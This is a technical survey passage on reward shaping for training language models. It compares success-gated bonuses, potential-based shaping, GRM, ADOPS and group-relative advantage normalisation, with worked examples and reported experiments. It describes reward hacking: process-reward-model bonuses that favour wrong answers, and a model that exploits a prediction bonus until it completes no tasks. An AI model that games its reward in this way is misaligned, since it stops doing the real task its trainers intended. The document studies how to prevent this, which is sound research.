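Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the last state's potential must be zero. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last state, so the agent would keep any potential added there. A success gate also takes back the bonus, but only if the attempt failed.

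Suppose an undiscounted task has three intermediate steps, each with a bonus of 0.1. In the potential-based version, the potential starts at 0, rises by 0.1 at each of these steps and returns to 0 at the end.

| Attempt | Ungated | Success gate | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails after earning all three bonuses | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeds directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Succeeds after earning all three bonuses | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 |

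Gating and potential-based shaping both make the failed attempt worth nothing. But gating makes the success with bonuses worth 0.3 more than the direct success, while potential-based shaping makes the two successes worth the same.

In terms of Grześ's equation, a success gate is potential-based shaping in which the final potential is set to zero after a failure but keeps its value after a success. If the potential is the running total of the bonuses earned so far, the undiscounted return is exactly the gated reward. For a language model, this total depends only on the state, as the theorem requires, because the state is all the text so far. The gate fixes the example with two endings if the designer counts the worthless one as a failure, because the agent then gets nothing for it and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the good one. But if both endings count as successes, the difference in their final potentials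 can still determine which one the agent prefers.

The gate doesn't affect the choice between policies when every successful attempt earns the same total bonus $b$. Each success is then worth $1 + b$ and each failure 0, so the policy with the highest success rate earns the most. This happens, for example, when the agent must pass through all three intermediate steps to solve the task and each gives its bonus only once. If the agent can skip or repeat a step, the bonus varies between successes and the break-even conditions for a gate apply. Potential-based shaping has no break-even point, since the comparison is always between success rates.

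Potential-based shaping also avoids some of the problems that faulty verifiers cause for a gate. In the earlier example, a gated bonus made checking more rewarding than not checking because the verifier wrongly accepted another 10% of the attempts that checked. If shaping cancels the bonus, checking earns 0.40 on average, compared with 0.50 for not checking. Shaping doesn't correct the verifier's errors, though. If the verifier wrongly accepted 25% of those attempts instead, checking would earn 0.55 on average, more than not checking, even without a bonus.

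Potential-based shaping also cancels penalties by the end of the episode. If a correct answer receives 1.2 in penalties along the way, a final term of +1.2 offsets them and the total is 1, so the answer can't rank below a failure, as it could under a gate.

This protection is a drawback when the designer wants the trained policy to keep the encouraged behaviour. Suppose the potential falls by 0.001 with every token, to encourage short answers. A correct answer of 500 tokens loses 0.5 as the model writes it, and one of 50 tokens loses 0.05, but both get the loss back at the end. Both therefore earn 1 in total, and the optimal policy need not be brief. With a success gate, correct answers would keep their penalties, so the shorter one would earn more.

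### Why the potential cancels from group-relative advantages

Potential-based shaping does nothing when an algorithm gives each response a single undiscounted reward and uses only group-relative advantages. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, the total reward of a response is

$$R_\Phi = R - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state is the prompt, which is the same for the whole group, so shaping subtracts the same constant from every reward. The group's average shifts by that constant and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the constant cancels from every group-relative advantage.

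If the prompt in the three-attempt example had a potential of 0.2, the returns would be −0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 instead of 0, 1 and 1. The advantages are −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71 in both cases. With the success gate, they are −1.38, +0.42 and +0.96, so the success that earned bonuses gets more than twice as much reinforcement as the direct one.

The cancellation also means that potential-based shaping can't help when every response in a group fails. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about agents that must find a distant goal in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. With a zero final potential, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. They keep the final potential so that near misses can earn more, and accept that this can change the best policy. To still learn a policy for the original task, they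 train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the task reward alone and supplies the final policy. The second learner therefore needs an algorithm that can learn from actions it didn't choose.

Potential-based shaping can affect learning if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extend the telescoping sum to start at any step $t$. With no discounting and a final potential of zero, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_t)$ from the reward still to come. After all three intermediate steps in the example, the potential is 0.3, so the next step gets a credit of 0.7 if the attempt succeeds and −0.3 if it fails. At the start, the credits are 1 and 0. A failure from a promising position therefore gives the steps that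 followed a larger penalty. The ranking of actions within a state doesn't change, but if the potential is a good estimate of the chance of success, subtracting it makes the learning signal less noisy.

The benefit can be larger when the algorithm learns a value function, which is a running estimate of future reward. For example, Q-learning updates its estimate for an action after every step, using the reward just received and its estimate for the next state. A rise in potential therefore changes the estimate immediately, long before the agent first reaches the goal. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with the potential added to its Q-values.

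Even a perfect potential may not help if the initial Q-values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with the potential equal to the best expected return from each square. The agent then earns 0 for an optimal action and less for any other. If all Q-values start well above 0, the agent has to try every action, because untested ones look better than anything it has tried. If they start well below 0, it can settle on a poor action because it tried that action early. With starting values of 1 or −1, the agent failed to learn the route within 100,000 training steps. Starting at 0 worked much better, and starting slightly below the value of an optimal action worked best.

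These results assume a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that in current systems both the learner and the source of guidance change during training. The paper treats as a separate question which guarantees still hold when value functions are learned and rewards are normalised.

### Methods between gating and potential-based shaping

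Many useful bonuses reward actions rather than states. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) examined an earlier method that tried to learn a potential from any bonus during training. The learned potential depended on the action as well as the state, so it could subtract different amounts from the values of two actions in the same state and change which one ranked higher. In a two-by-two grid with a bonus for moving away from the goal, the agent never learned the best route, even with extra exploration. The paper's correction let the agent find that route but slowed learning, even when the bonus was helpful.

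Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), phases the bonus out. The agent keeps separate estimates for the task reward and the bonus, and chooses actions by a weighted combination of the two. The weight on the bonus falls steadily from 1 to 0, after which only the task reward counts. PIES found the best route in the small grid despite the harmful bonus, and a helpful bonus sped up learning in two larger tasks. However, they set the speed of the phase-out according to whether the bonus was helpful or harmful, which a designer often doesn't know in advance. They removed the harmful bonus over 5 attempts and the helpful one over 50.

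Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried PIES on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which agents seldom find any reward without a bonus for exploring. They phased the bonus out by the middle of training. This restored the right objective, but the agent still needed the bonus to pursue it. Its score rose at first, then fell sharply as the bonus's weight approached zero and never recovered.

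Another approach gives the bonus during the attempt and takes it back later. Forbes and colleagues (2024) subtract all the accumulated bonuses at the last step, which turns almost any bonus into a potential-based one. With discounting, a late deduction must be much larger than the bonuses it offsets. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and an attempt lasts 1,000 steps, bonuses worth 0.3 at the start require a final deduction of about 6,900. When they used this method on Montezuma's Revenge, the agent never scored. Taking back each bonus one step after giving it worked better, but not as well as leaving the bonus uncorrected.

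Both versions belong to a family called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), in which a matching deduction offsets every bonus. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt GRM to language models, where the lack of discounting removes the problem of huge refunds. They subtract the attempt's mean bonus $\bar{F}$ from the bonus at each step:

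$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

The adjusted bonuses always add up to zero, so an attempt's total reward equals its task reward. The bonus has no effect on an algorithm that uses only this total, as with any potential-based reward.

GRM's guarantee about the total adjustment doesn't extend to algorithms that credit each step with the rewards from that step onward, so these algorithms can still favour the bonus. Suppose a response has ten steps, and only the tenth earns a bonus, of 0.1. Subtracting the mean of 0.01 from every step leaves the tenth with 0.09 and each of the others with -0.01. The total is zero, but the tenth step still gets a credit of 0.09 because of the bonus. Ordinary potential-based shaping doesn't have this problem, because its adjustment from any step onward depends only on the state at that step.

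Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the bonus only where it would alter which actions are best. It lowers the bonus for an action that is suboptimal for the task just enough to keep it suboptimal overall, and raises the bonus for an optimal action where necessary to keep it optimal. On Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS scored higher than PIES and GRM. A version that introduced the correction gradually also beat the uncorrected bonus, by a statistically significant margin over 20 runs.

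Müller and Kudenko note that only potential-based shaping is safe without assumptions about a task's rewards and how its states change. ADOPS can go beyond that form because it uses information about the task. The language-model version in the 2026 paper by Forbes and colleagues looks at whether the finished attempt was correct. Let $B$ be the total bonus an attempt earns, and $B^*$ the highest total on any correct attempt at the same prompt, or 0 if that is higher. For a whole attempt, the correction amounts to

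$$B' = \begin{cases} \max(B,\; B^*) & \text{if the attempt succeeded} \\ \min(B,\; 1 + B^* - \epsilon) & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. In the three-attempt example, $B^*$ is 0.3, so the failure earns 0.3 and both successes earn 1.3. This is nearly the reverse of a success gate. ADOPS lets failures keep different bonuses, up to a cap just below the best success, and makes the bonuses on successes equal. Failed attempts can therefore still differ in reward, which could help a model that hasn't yet found a correct answer.

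This advantage becomes a drawback if the model can't solve the task reliably. Forbes and colleagues assume that whether each response is right or wrong is fixed in advance, so the best possible policy always gives a right one. A real model may have to choose between habits with different success rates. Suppose it succeeds 5% of the time when it doesn't check its work and never when it does, and a check earns 0.3. Under ADOPS, not checking earns 0.05 on average, but checking earns 0.3, because failures keep their bonuses. With a success gate or potential-based shaping, the checking policy would earn nothing.

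### How often a stepwise bonus favours the wrong response

In the 2026 paper, Forbes and colleagues also examine rewards from process reward models, which score each step of a response's reasoning and not just its final answer. They use VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 responses to 5,750 test questions across multiple subjects. Each line of reasoning is labeled 1 if good and −1 if poor. If a response's reward is the sum of these labels plus 1 for a correct answer, a wrong response earns more than a correct one when it has two more good lines and no additional poor lines. This advantage has no cap, so a long, plausible argument for a wrong answer can earn more than a short argument for the correct one.

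For each question, Forbes and colleagues found the highest total among the responses. They counted a wrong response with that total as a false positive and a correct response with a lower total as a false negative. The percentages are shares of all responses. Delta is an earlier method for correcting rewards from process reward models.

| Reward | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
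| Original | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

The 3.2% looks small only because just 10.6% of responses reached the maximum under the original reward. About three in ten of those were wrong. Delta almost eliminated the false negatives but produced four times as many false positives, which are the worse error when the aim is to solve the task.

This table comes from stored responses rather than a training run, so it shows which responses each reward would favour, but not whether a model would learn to exploit the original reward or learn faster with a corrected one. The zeros for GRM follow from its arithmetic. It adds nothing to any response's total, so every correct response scores 1 and every wrong one scores 0.

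Forbes and colleagues didn't test a success gate. On the same data, a gate would stop wrong responses from outranking any correct response with a positive total. Correct responses with fewer good lines would still rank below correct ones with more, and would count as false negatives in the table. These rankings are a distortion if the designer wants only right answers, but they are the purpose of the bonus if the designer also wants better reasoning.

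## Theory: how a gate changes the learning signal during training

Under a success gate, every failed attempt earns 0, so when a model mostly fails, the training algorithm has few differences in reward to learn from. The gate therefore affects how fast the model learns and which questions it learns from, as well as which policy is best.

### Why a gated bonus teaches little when success is rare

Suppose the question-answering model searches on a fraction $q$ of its attempts. It succeeds with probability $p_1$ when it searches and $p_0$ when it doesn't. With a gated bonus $\lambda$, its expected reward is

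$$J_{\text{gated}} = q\,p_1(1+\lambda) + (1-q)\,p_0$$

Before any normalisation, the push toward searching more often is the slope of the expected reward with respect to $q$:

$$\text{ungated:}\quad (p_1 - p_0) + \lambda \qquad\qquad \text{gated:}\quad (p_1 - p_0) + \lambda\,p_1$$

The task reward contributes $p_1 - p_0$ with or without a gate. The bonus adds $\lambda$ without a gate but only $\lambda p_1$ with one, so when the success rate $p_1$ is 1%, the gated bonus contributes a hundredth as much as the ungated one.

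This scaling is partly what the designer wants. If searching raises success from 1% to 2%, the task reward gives searching an expected advantage of 0.01. An ungated bonus of 0.3 adds thirty times that and dominates the learning signal, while a gated one adds only 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. But the total advantage with the gate is then only 0.016, which sampling noise can easily hide.

The gate can also discourage a behaviour that the model hasn't yet learned to use well. Suppose searching at first lowers success from 5% to 3%, because the model can't make sense of the results. The gated push is −0.02 + 0.009 = −0.011, so training discourages searching, and the model may never practise it enough to benefit. The ungated push is −0.02 + 0.3 = +0.28, so training would encourage searching despite the lower success rate.

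*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) proves a related result for training on correctness alone. In its model, reasoning is a series of choices, and training uses only successful attempts. A choice becomes more likely only if making it raises the chance of success. With a poor starting model, even a correct intermediate step may not do so, and training can settle on worse reasoning. A gated bonus relaxes this condition only slightly. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the slope above favours a behaviour that keeps at least 77% of the success rate, the same break-even point as for the best policy.

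### The odds of getting a useful group

Group-relative methods use a small group of attempts at each prompt rather than these averages directly, and most groups from a hard prompt contain no successes. The table gives the probabilities for eight independent attempts.

| Success rate | At least one success | At least two successes | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.27% | about 0% |
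| 10% | 57% | 18.7% | about 0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 96.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | about 100% | about 100% | 43% |
| 99% | about 100% | about 100% | 92% |

The second column matters because a gated bonus teaches the model to prefer one kind of success over another, which requires a group that contains both kinds. If half of the successes include a search, a group at a 1% success rate contains both kinds only 0.14% of the time. A training step with 512 such prompts would produce, on average, fewer than one group in which the bonus could teach this preference.

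Taking more attempts per prompt helps, but a prompt the model rarely solves needs many. The task reward gives no signal unless the group of attempts contains both a success and a failure. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that this takes an average of 3 attempts when the success rate is 50% and 100 when it is 1%. At 1%, a 90% chance of getting both takes 229 attempts, and by the same arithmetic a 90% chance of two successes takes about 390. The problem also continues after the cold start, the early phase in which the model almost never succeeds. In the training run that *Knapsack RL* describes, about 20% of prompts still produced only failures late in training.

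When a group of attempts includes a success, the update is fairly large. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows that the reward's contribution to the update from one prompt is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 1 and −1, that standard deviation is 1 when half the attempts succeed, 0.66 when one in eight does, and 0 when none does. The main obstacle is therefore that groups seldom include a success.

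Even so, the update is too small for such a rare success. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that group-relative methods severely underestimate the advantage of correct answers on very hard prompts and overestimate it on very easy ones. At a 1% success rate, a correct answer's reward is 9.95 standard deviations above the model's true average. If it is the only success in a group of eight, however, it gets an advantage of 2.65, because the group's success rate is 12.5%. At a 99% success rate, the true advantage is 0.10, but a correct answer in a group of eight with one failure gets 0.38.

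### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the best-known method that trains on group-relative advantages. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages stay the same when every reward in the group is multiplied by the same positive number, as they do when a constant is added to every reward. This has odd consequences for a bonus, as four groups of four attempts show.

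| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All failed, one searched, ungated bonus | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| One success, which searched, gated bonus | 1.3, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All solved, one searched, gated bonus of 0.1 | 1.1, 1, 1, 1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All solved, three searched, gated bonus | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

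When every attempt fails, an ungated search bonus is the only difference in reward between them, so the algorithm reinforces a failed attempt that searched as strongly as it would reinforce a lone correct answer. Cutting the bonus from 0.3 to 0.003 changes almost nothing. The bonus can help a model that never succeeds start learning, since searching more may lead it to right answers, but it can also teach the model to search and do nothing else. With a gate, all four attempts earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

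*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that an ungated auxiliary reward can reduce task success to zero. Wang trained language models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for completing a task. At each step the model also predicted its next observation and earned a bonus of 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These bonuses added up to at most 0.1 per attempt, or 1% of the reward for success. The 4-billion-parameter model at first did better with the bonus than without it, reaching 34% success after 25 training steps. Its success rate then declined, and from training step 85 it completed no tasks. It predicted its observations perfectly and used up all 50 steps of every attempt. Without the bonus, the same model reached 49.5%.

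The bonus resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its protection for two reasons. The potential depends on the model's own predictions, and Wang's training code compares individual steps, so it never uses the sum over an attempt. Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help, as expected from the algebra, and all three runs ended with success at 1% or below. Discarding the groups in which every attempt failed prevented the collapse, though success reached only 39.6%. In another run, Wang replaced the bonus with random noise of the same size. The model reached 23.4% success without collapsing, so amplified noise is harmful even when there is nothing to exploit. Most of these variants were run only once, but both the algebra and the run without the failed groups support the link between those groups and the collapse.

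When exactly one attempt in a group succeeds, a gated bonus has no effect. Rewards of 1.3, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 0 give the same advantages after division by the standard deviation, so the successful attempt gets the same reinforcement whether or not it searched. At a 1% success rate, nearly all groups with any success have exactly one. The gate's expected push of $\lambda p_1$ was already small, and the division removes most of it.

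**When every attempt succeeds**, the bonus again gets full weight whatever its size. The three correct answers without a search get the same negative advantage as three wrong answers beside a right one. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this for a method that has no answer key and rewards agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts. When all attempts agree, the size of the auxiliary reward cancels from the advantages. If they agree on a wrong answer, the auxiliary reward reinforces some of these wrong attempts over others at full strength. The same can happen with a success gate whose verifier accepts wrong answers.

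**When some attempts succeed and others fail**, $\lambda$ works roughly as a designer would expect, as long as the group has at least two successes. With rewards of 1.3, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages of the two correct answers differ by 0.51. Reducing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 shrinks that difference to 0.19.

But the control disappears abruptly when every attempt in the group is correct. With a gated bonus of 0.01 and a group of eight, the gap in advantage between a correct answer with a search and one without is about 0.02 if four attempts are correct and 0.03 if seven are. If all eight are correct, the gap is at least 2.

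A gate therefore shifts the bonus's influence from hard prompts to easy ones and, as the model improves, from early training to late training. A bonus meant to help the model find its first successes will help least when it is most needed. The timing suits a brevity bonus better, since the model can most safely shorten its answers on easy questions. In either case, $\lambda$ controls less than the formula suggests, because it has no effect in groups with one success and only its sign matters in groups with eight successes.

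### Correct answers that training pushes down

In the last row of the table, the correct answer without a search gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a single wrong answer would get among three right ones. The algorithm therefore pushes the model away from this correct answer, even though the reward function ranks every success above every failure.

A correct answer gets a negative advantage whenever it earns less than the group's average. With a gated bonus of 0.3, a correct answer without the behaviour can fall below the average only if more than 77% of the group is correct. Larger penalties can push a correct answer below the average when a much smaller share is correct. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three correct answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and three wrong ones. A length penalty lowers the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and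 the wrong ones still earn 0. The average is 0.255, so the advantage of the longest correct answer falls from 1 to about −0.17. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that the problem is hard to avoid when, say, 15 of 16 answers are correct, because the advantages must add up to zero and there is only one wrong answer to offset the positive ones.

Li and colleagues call this the root cause of the accuracy that models lose when trained to be brief. That may be too strong. If the designer has decided that long correct answers are worth less than the model's average answer, a negative advantage is appropriate, because making those answers rarer raises the average reward. In the paper's example, the wrong answers also get much more negative advantages than the long correct one. But the habits behind a long correct answer, such as checking a result or trying a second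 approach, may be the ones the model needs on harder questions, so discouraging them on easy questions could reduce accuracy on harder ones.

The DRPO method compares the length of each correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers and converts it into a positive weight. A long correct answer gets less reinforcement than a short one, but training never discourages it. On easy school maths, DRPO cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's output length by 77% and its performance by 1.1%, while the closest competing method cut length by 68% and performance by 4.3%. DRPO also replaces GRPO's training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

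In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) calculate advantages in the usual way and then correct them. They raise any negative advantage of a correct answer to the smallest positive advantage in the group, and lower any positive advantage of a wrong answer to zero. The second correction is necessary because they give overlong answers a reward of −1, which can give an ordinary wrong answer a positive advantage by comparison. They also increase the length penalty with the number of correct attempts, so it mainly affects easy questions.

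A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method wrote 36% less than one trained with plain GRPO, with almost the same average accuracy (71.1% against 71.3%), but it scored two to three points lower on the two hardest tests. The method also gives less credit to whatever the model writes after first reaching the right answer, so the reduction in length can't all be attributed to clipping.

### Dropping the standard deviation

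The simplest repair is to subtract the average and stop there. The size of the bonus then matters again:

| Rewards | Advantages without division |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1.3, 0, 0, 0 | +0.975, −0.325, −0.325, −0.325 |
| 1.1, 1, 1, 1 | +0.075, −0.025, −0.025, −0.025 |
| 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1 | +0.075, +0.075, +0.075, −0.225 |

With this change, a lone success gets 30% more reinforcement if it used a search, and a bonus of 0.1 in a group where every attempt succeeded counts for a tenth as much as a correct answer among failures. In Wang's experiment, this change alone raised final success from about zero to 51.6%. A run with the same change but no prediction bonus reached 52.6%, so the bonus no longer hurt performance but did not improve it either.

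*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found that training improved faster without dividing by the standard deviation. Its rewards are graded scores for open-ended writing, and the division makes answers scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 look as different as answers scoring 0, 0.5 and 1.

Dropping the division doesn't create a learning signal when all four answers in a group fail, because the success gate still gives each a reward of 0. The correct answer in the last row of the table also still gets a negative advantage, though it is much closer to zero.

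The amplification is also sometimes useful. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and an ungated reward of 1 for using the required format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of the model's outputs had the correct format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%. They attribute this to unstable training. Another possible explanation is that the model had been learning the format mainly from groups that tied on correctness, where the division gives the small format reward full weight.

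### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues propose a different repair, GDPO, because they observe that adding the rewards together before normalising them loses information. Suppose the model makes two attempts at a prompt and can earn two separate rewards of 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which makes the numbers smaller than the earlier convention would.) Totals of 1 and 2 give the same advantages, and so do totals of 0 and 2, even though the better attempt then meets both goals and the other meets neither.

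GDPO normalises each reward within the group first, multiplies each result by a chosen weight $w$, and then adds them:

$$A_i = w_{\text{task}}\,\frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{sd}(r)} + w_{\text{aux}}\,\frac{b_i - \bar{b}}{\text{sd}(b)}$$

With equal weights, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

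GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues describe three attempts, where the first two earn only reward A and the third earns only reward B. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, although the paper says its advantages would be non-zero, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and add up to zero.

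For a gated bonus, GDPO fixes the problem in groups with one success. If that success searched, it is the only rollout to earn either reward, and with $w_{\text{aux}} = 0.3$ it gets 30% more reinforcement than a lone success that didn't search. In an all-solved group, the weight also limits the bonus to 0.3 times its full strength. The normalisation cancels the size of the bonus itself in every group, so only the weight can adjust its effect.

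Even adjusting the weight gives only coarse control when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. Liu and colleagues found that cutting the weight on an ungated length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran too long, which is partly why they then tested a gated version.

Results with separate normalisation are mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared it with normalising the sum of the rewards, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with several rewards. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation but drifted down without it. In Wang's experiment, a version of GDPO avoided collapse but did worse than training without the bonus. Verma tried four variants and none beat a reward gated on correctness, though these results come from one practitioner's logs and one run ended when it ran out of memory.

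*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) tests GDPO with gated bonuses. It first works through an example with eight attempts and equal weights. If all eight are correct and one has an auxiliary score 0.01 below the rest, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47 before batch rescaling. A wrong answer in a group that is half right and half wrong gets −1.87, so a trivial difference in length can be penalized more than a wrong answer.

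They then trained three models on a mixture of maths, programming, instruction following and writing, with a gated length reward on every task and a gated quality score on writing. For one 4-billion-parameter model, removing the gated rewards raised the maths score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. By the end of training with the gated rewards, 16% of the maths groups the model learned from were entirely correct, so what it learned from them depended only on the length reward.

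Halving the weight of the gated rewards recovered far less of the maths score than removing them did. GRPO without the division stayed more than six points below the run with no gated rewards. On all three models, PAPO, an earlier method that normalises auxiliary scores only among correct answers, had the lowest maths score of the seven existing methods compared. Unlike DRPO, PAPO can still make a correct answer less likely.

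Leng and colleagues' fix adjusts the normalised auxiliary scores as little as possible while ensuring that an attempt with a higher task score never gets a lower auxiliary score, and that attempts with full task marks all get the same auxiliary score. It raised maths scores by at least 6.3 points over GDPO on every model, and average scores over all four tasks by more than four points.

The maths gain came from the condition on full marks. Every correct maths answer has full marks, so this condition also stops the length reward from favouring short correct answers over long ones. During training, the average length score of correct maths answers fell, meaning that the answers exceeded their target lengths by more.

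## Experiments: gated against ungated rewards in language models

If the theory is right, a gate should matter most where a model usually fails the task but can still earn the bonus. Several research groups have tested this by training the same model with and without a gate. The gate helped in most of their comparisons but made little difference in some. One large effect came from a reward that works differently from an ordinary success gate.

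### Rewarding brevity in wrong answers

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, tested a gate on a length reward. Their method, Just-Enough Thinking (JET), trains a reasoning model to stop once it has worked out enough to answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model first writes three full responses to a maths problem. The training code then cuts copies of each response off after 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning, adds an instruction to stop thinking, and has the model answer. This gives twelve responses per problem, nine of them shortened.

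A correct answer earns 0.9 and the required format earns 0.1. Correct answers also earn a length reward, which depends on where their length falls between those of the shortest and longest correct answers to the same problem. With the paper's settings, this reward is 1.19 for the shortest and 0.05 for the longest. In the required format, a correct answer therefore earns between 1.05 and 2.19 in total, and a wrong answer earns 0.1.

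Han and colleagues then trained the model again with the length reward on every answer, right or wrong. If the same scale covers all twelve responses, a wrong answer earns 1.29 if it is the shortest, while a correct answer earns 1.05 if it is the longest. Quick wrong answers would also be common, because the training code produces them by cutting the reasoning short. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, only about half of the correct answers stayed correct after a cut at 25%.

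| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| No length reward | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Length reward for correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Length reward for all answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

The accuracies are averages over five sets of maths problems. The token counts are the paper's reported averages. Simple averages of its token counts for the five sets are higher, but the four models rank in the same order.

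Removing the gate lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, which is consistent with a reward that can be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. The effect on length is harder to explain, because the model rewarded for every short answer wrote more than a model with no length reward. Han and colleagues argue that short wrong answers and long correct ones earned similar amounts, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers and encouraged longer ones. But even weak pressure to be brief should not make answers longer than they would be with no pressure.

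A simpler explanation is that the ungated run taught the model very little. On four of the five test sets, its accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, and its answer length stayed within about 12%. The rewards for correctness and brevity may have conflicted often enough to cancel much of the learning.

Han and colleagues also changed the reward weights while keeping the gate in place. Raising the weight on length from 1 to 1.5 and the weight on correctness from 0.9 to 1 reduced accuracy to 60.3% and increased the average length to 4,482 tokens, almost exactly the same results as removing the gate. Leaving the length weight at 1 and raising the correctness weight to 1.5 also gave long answers, at 4,547 tokens on average. Both changes made answers about two-thirds longer, although the first increased the relative weight on length and the second reduced it.

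That pattern suggests unstable training, and the paper reports only one result for each setting. The ungated run also used the same weights as the gated method, although a reward that every answer can earn may need a smaller weight. The experiment is evidence that this length reward works badly without a gate, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much the gate helps.

### A gate or a smaller weight

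A designer who cares more about correctness than brevity could shrink the length reward instead of gating it. Liu and colleagues compared the two options using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 40,000 competition-level maths problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and an answer within 4,000 tokens earned another 1.

On AIME, the share of answers over the length limit clearly rose only when Liu and colleagues cut the weight on the ungated length reward to 0.25. They then restored the full weight and added a success gate. They trained with both ordinary GRPO and their own GDPO, which normalises the two rewards separately. Each cell below gives the result without the gate, then with it.

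| Test | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.1% → 93.2% | 0.5% → 2.7% | 93.9% → 93.9% | 0.1% → 1.4% |
| AIME | 50.2% → 53.3% | 2.1% → 29.2% | 53.1% → 57.7% | 0.2% → 12.3% |
| AMC | 83.8% → 82.9% | 0.6% → 8.6% | 84.0% → 85.9% | 0.3% → 3.8% |
| Minerva | 53.2% → 53.2% | 0.2% → 2.5% | 53.8% → 53.4% | 0.1% → 1.0% |
| Olympiad | 60.2% → 59.1% | 1.1% → 10.3% | 59.7% → 60.8% | 0.4% → 6.2% |
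| Average | 68.3% → 68.3% | 0.9% → 10.7% | 68.9% → 70.3% | 0.2% → 4.9% |

With GRPO, the gate did not improve average accuracy. Accuracy rose on AIME, stayed the same on Minerva and fell slightly on the other three tests, while about twelve times as many answers exceeded the length limit. With GDPO, average accuracy rose by 1.4 points, mostly because of AIME. Liu and colleagues say GDPO makes better use of the looser length limit.

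The gate loosened the length limit most on AIME, the test where the model had exceeded the limit most often before training. The theory predicts this, because a gate removes the pressure to be brief on problems the model can't solve.

Without the gate, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. The correctness of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the gate dipped only slightly before recovering. The gate also made the length reward's weight easier to use. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.25 with the gate steadily increased the share of long answers on both MATH and AIME, whereas the same reduction without the gate had erratic effects.

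The gate lengthened answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment and shortened them in Han and colleagues'. These results are compatible because the two models had responded differently to the ungated reward. Liu and colleagues' model had learned to be brief from it, so a gate that exempted wrong answers could only lengthen its answers. Han and colleagues' model had apparently learned little from it, so the gate had little brevity to undo.

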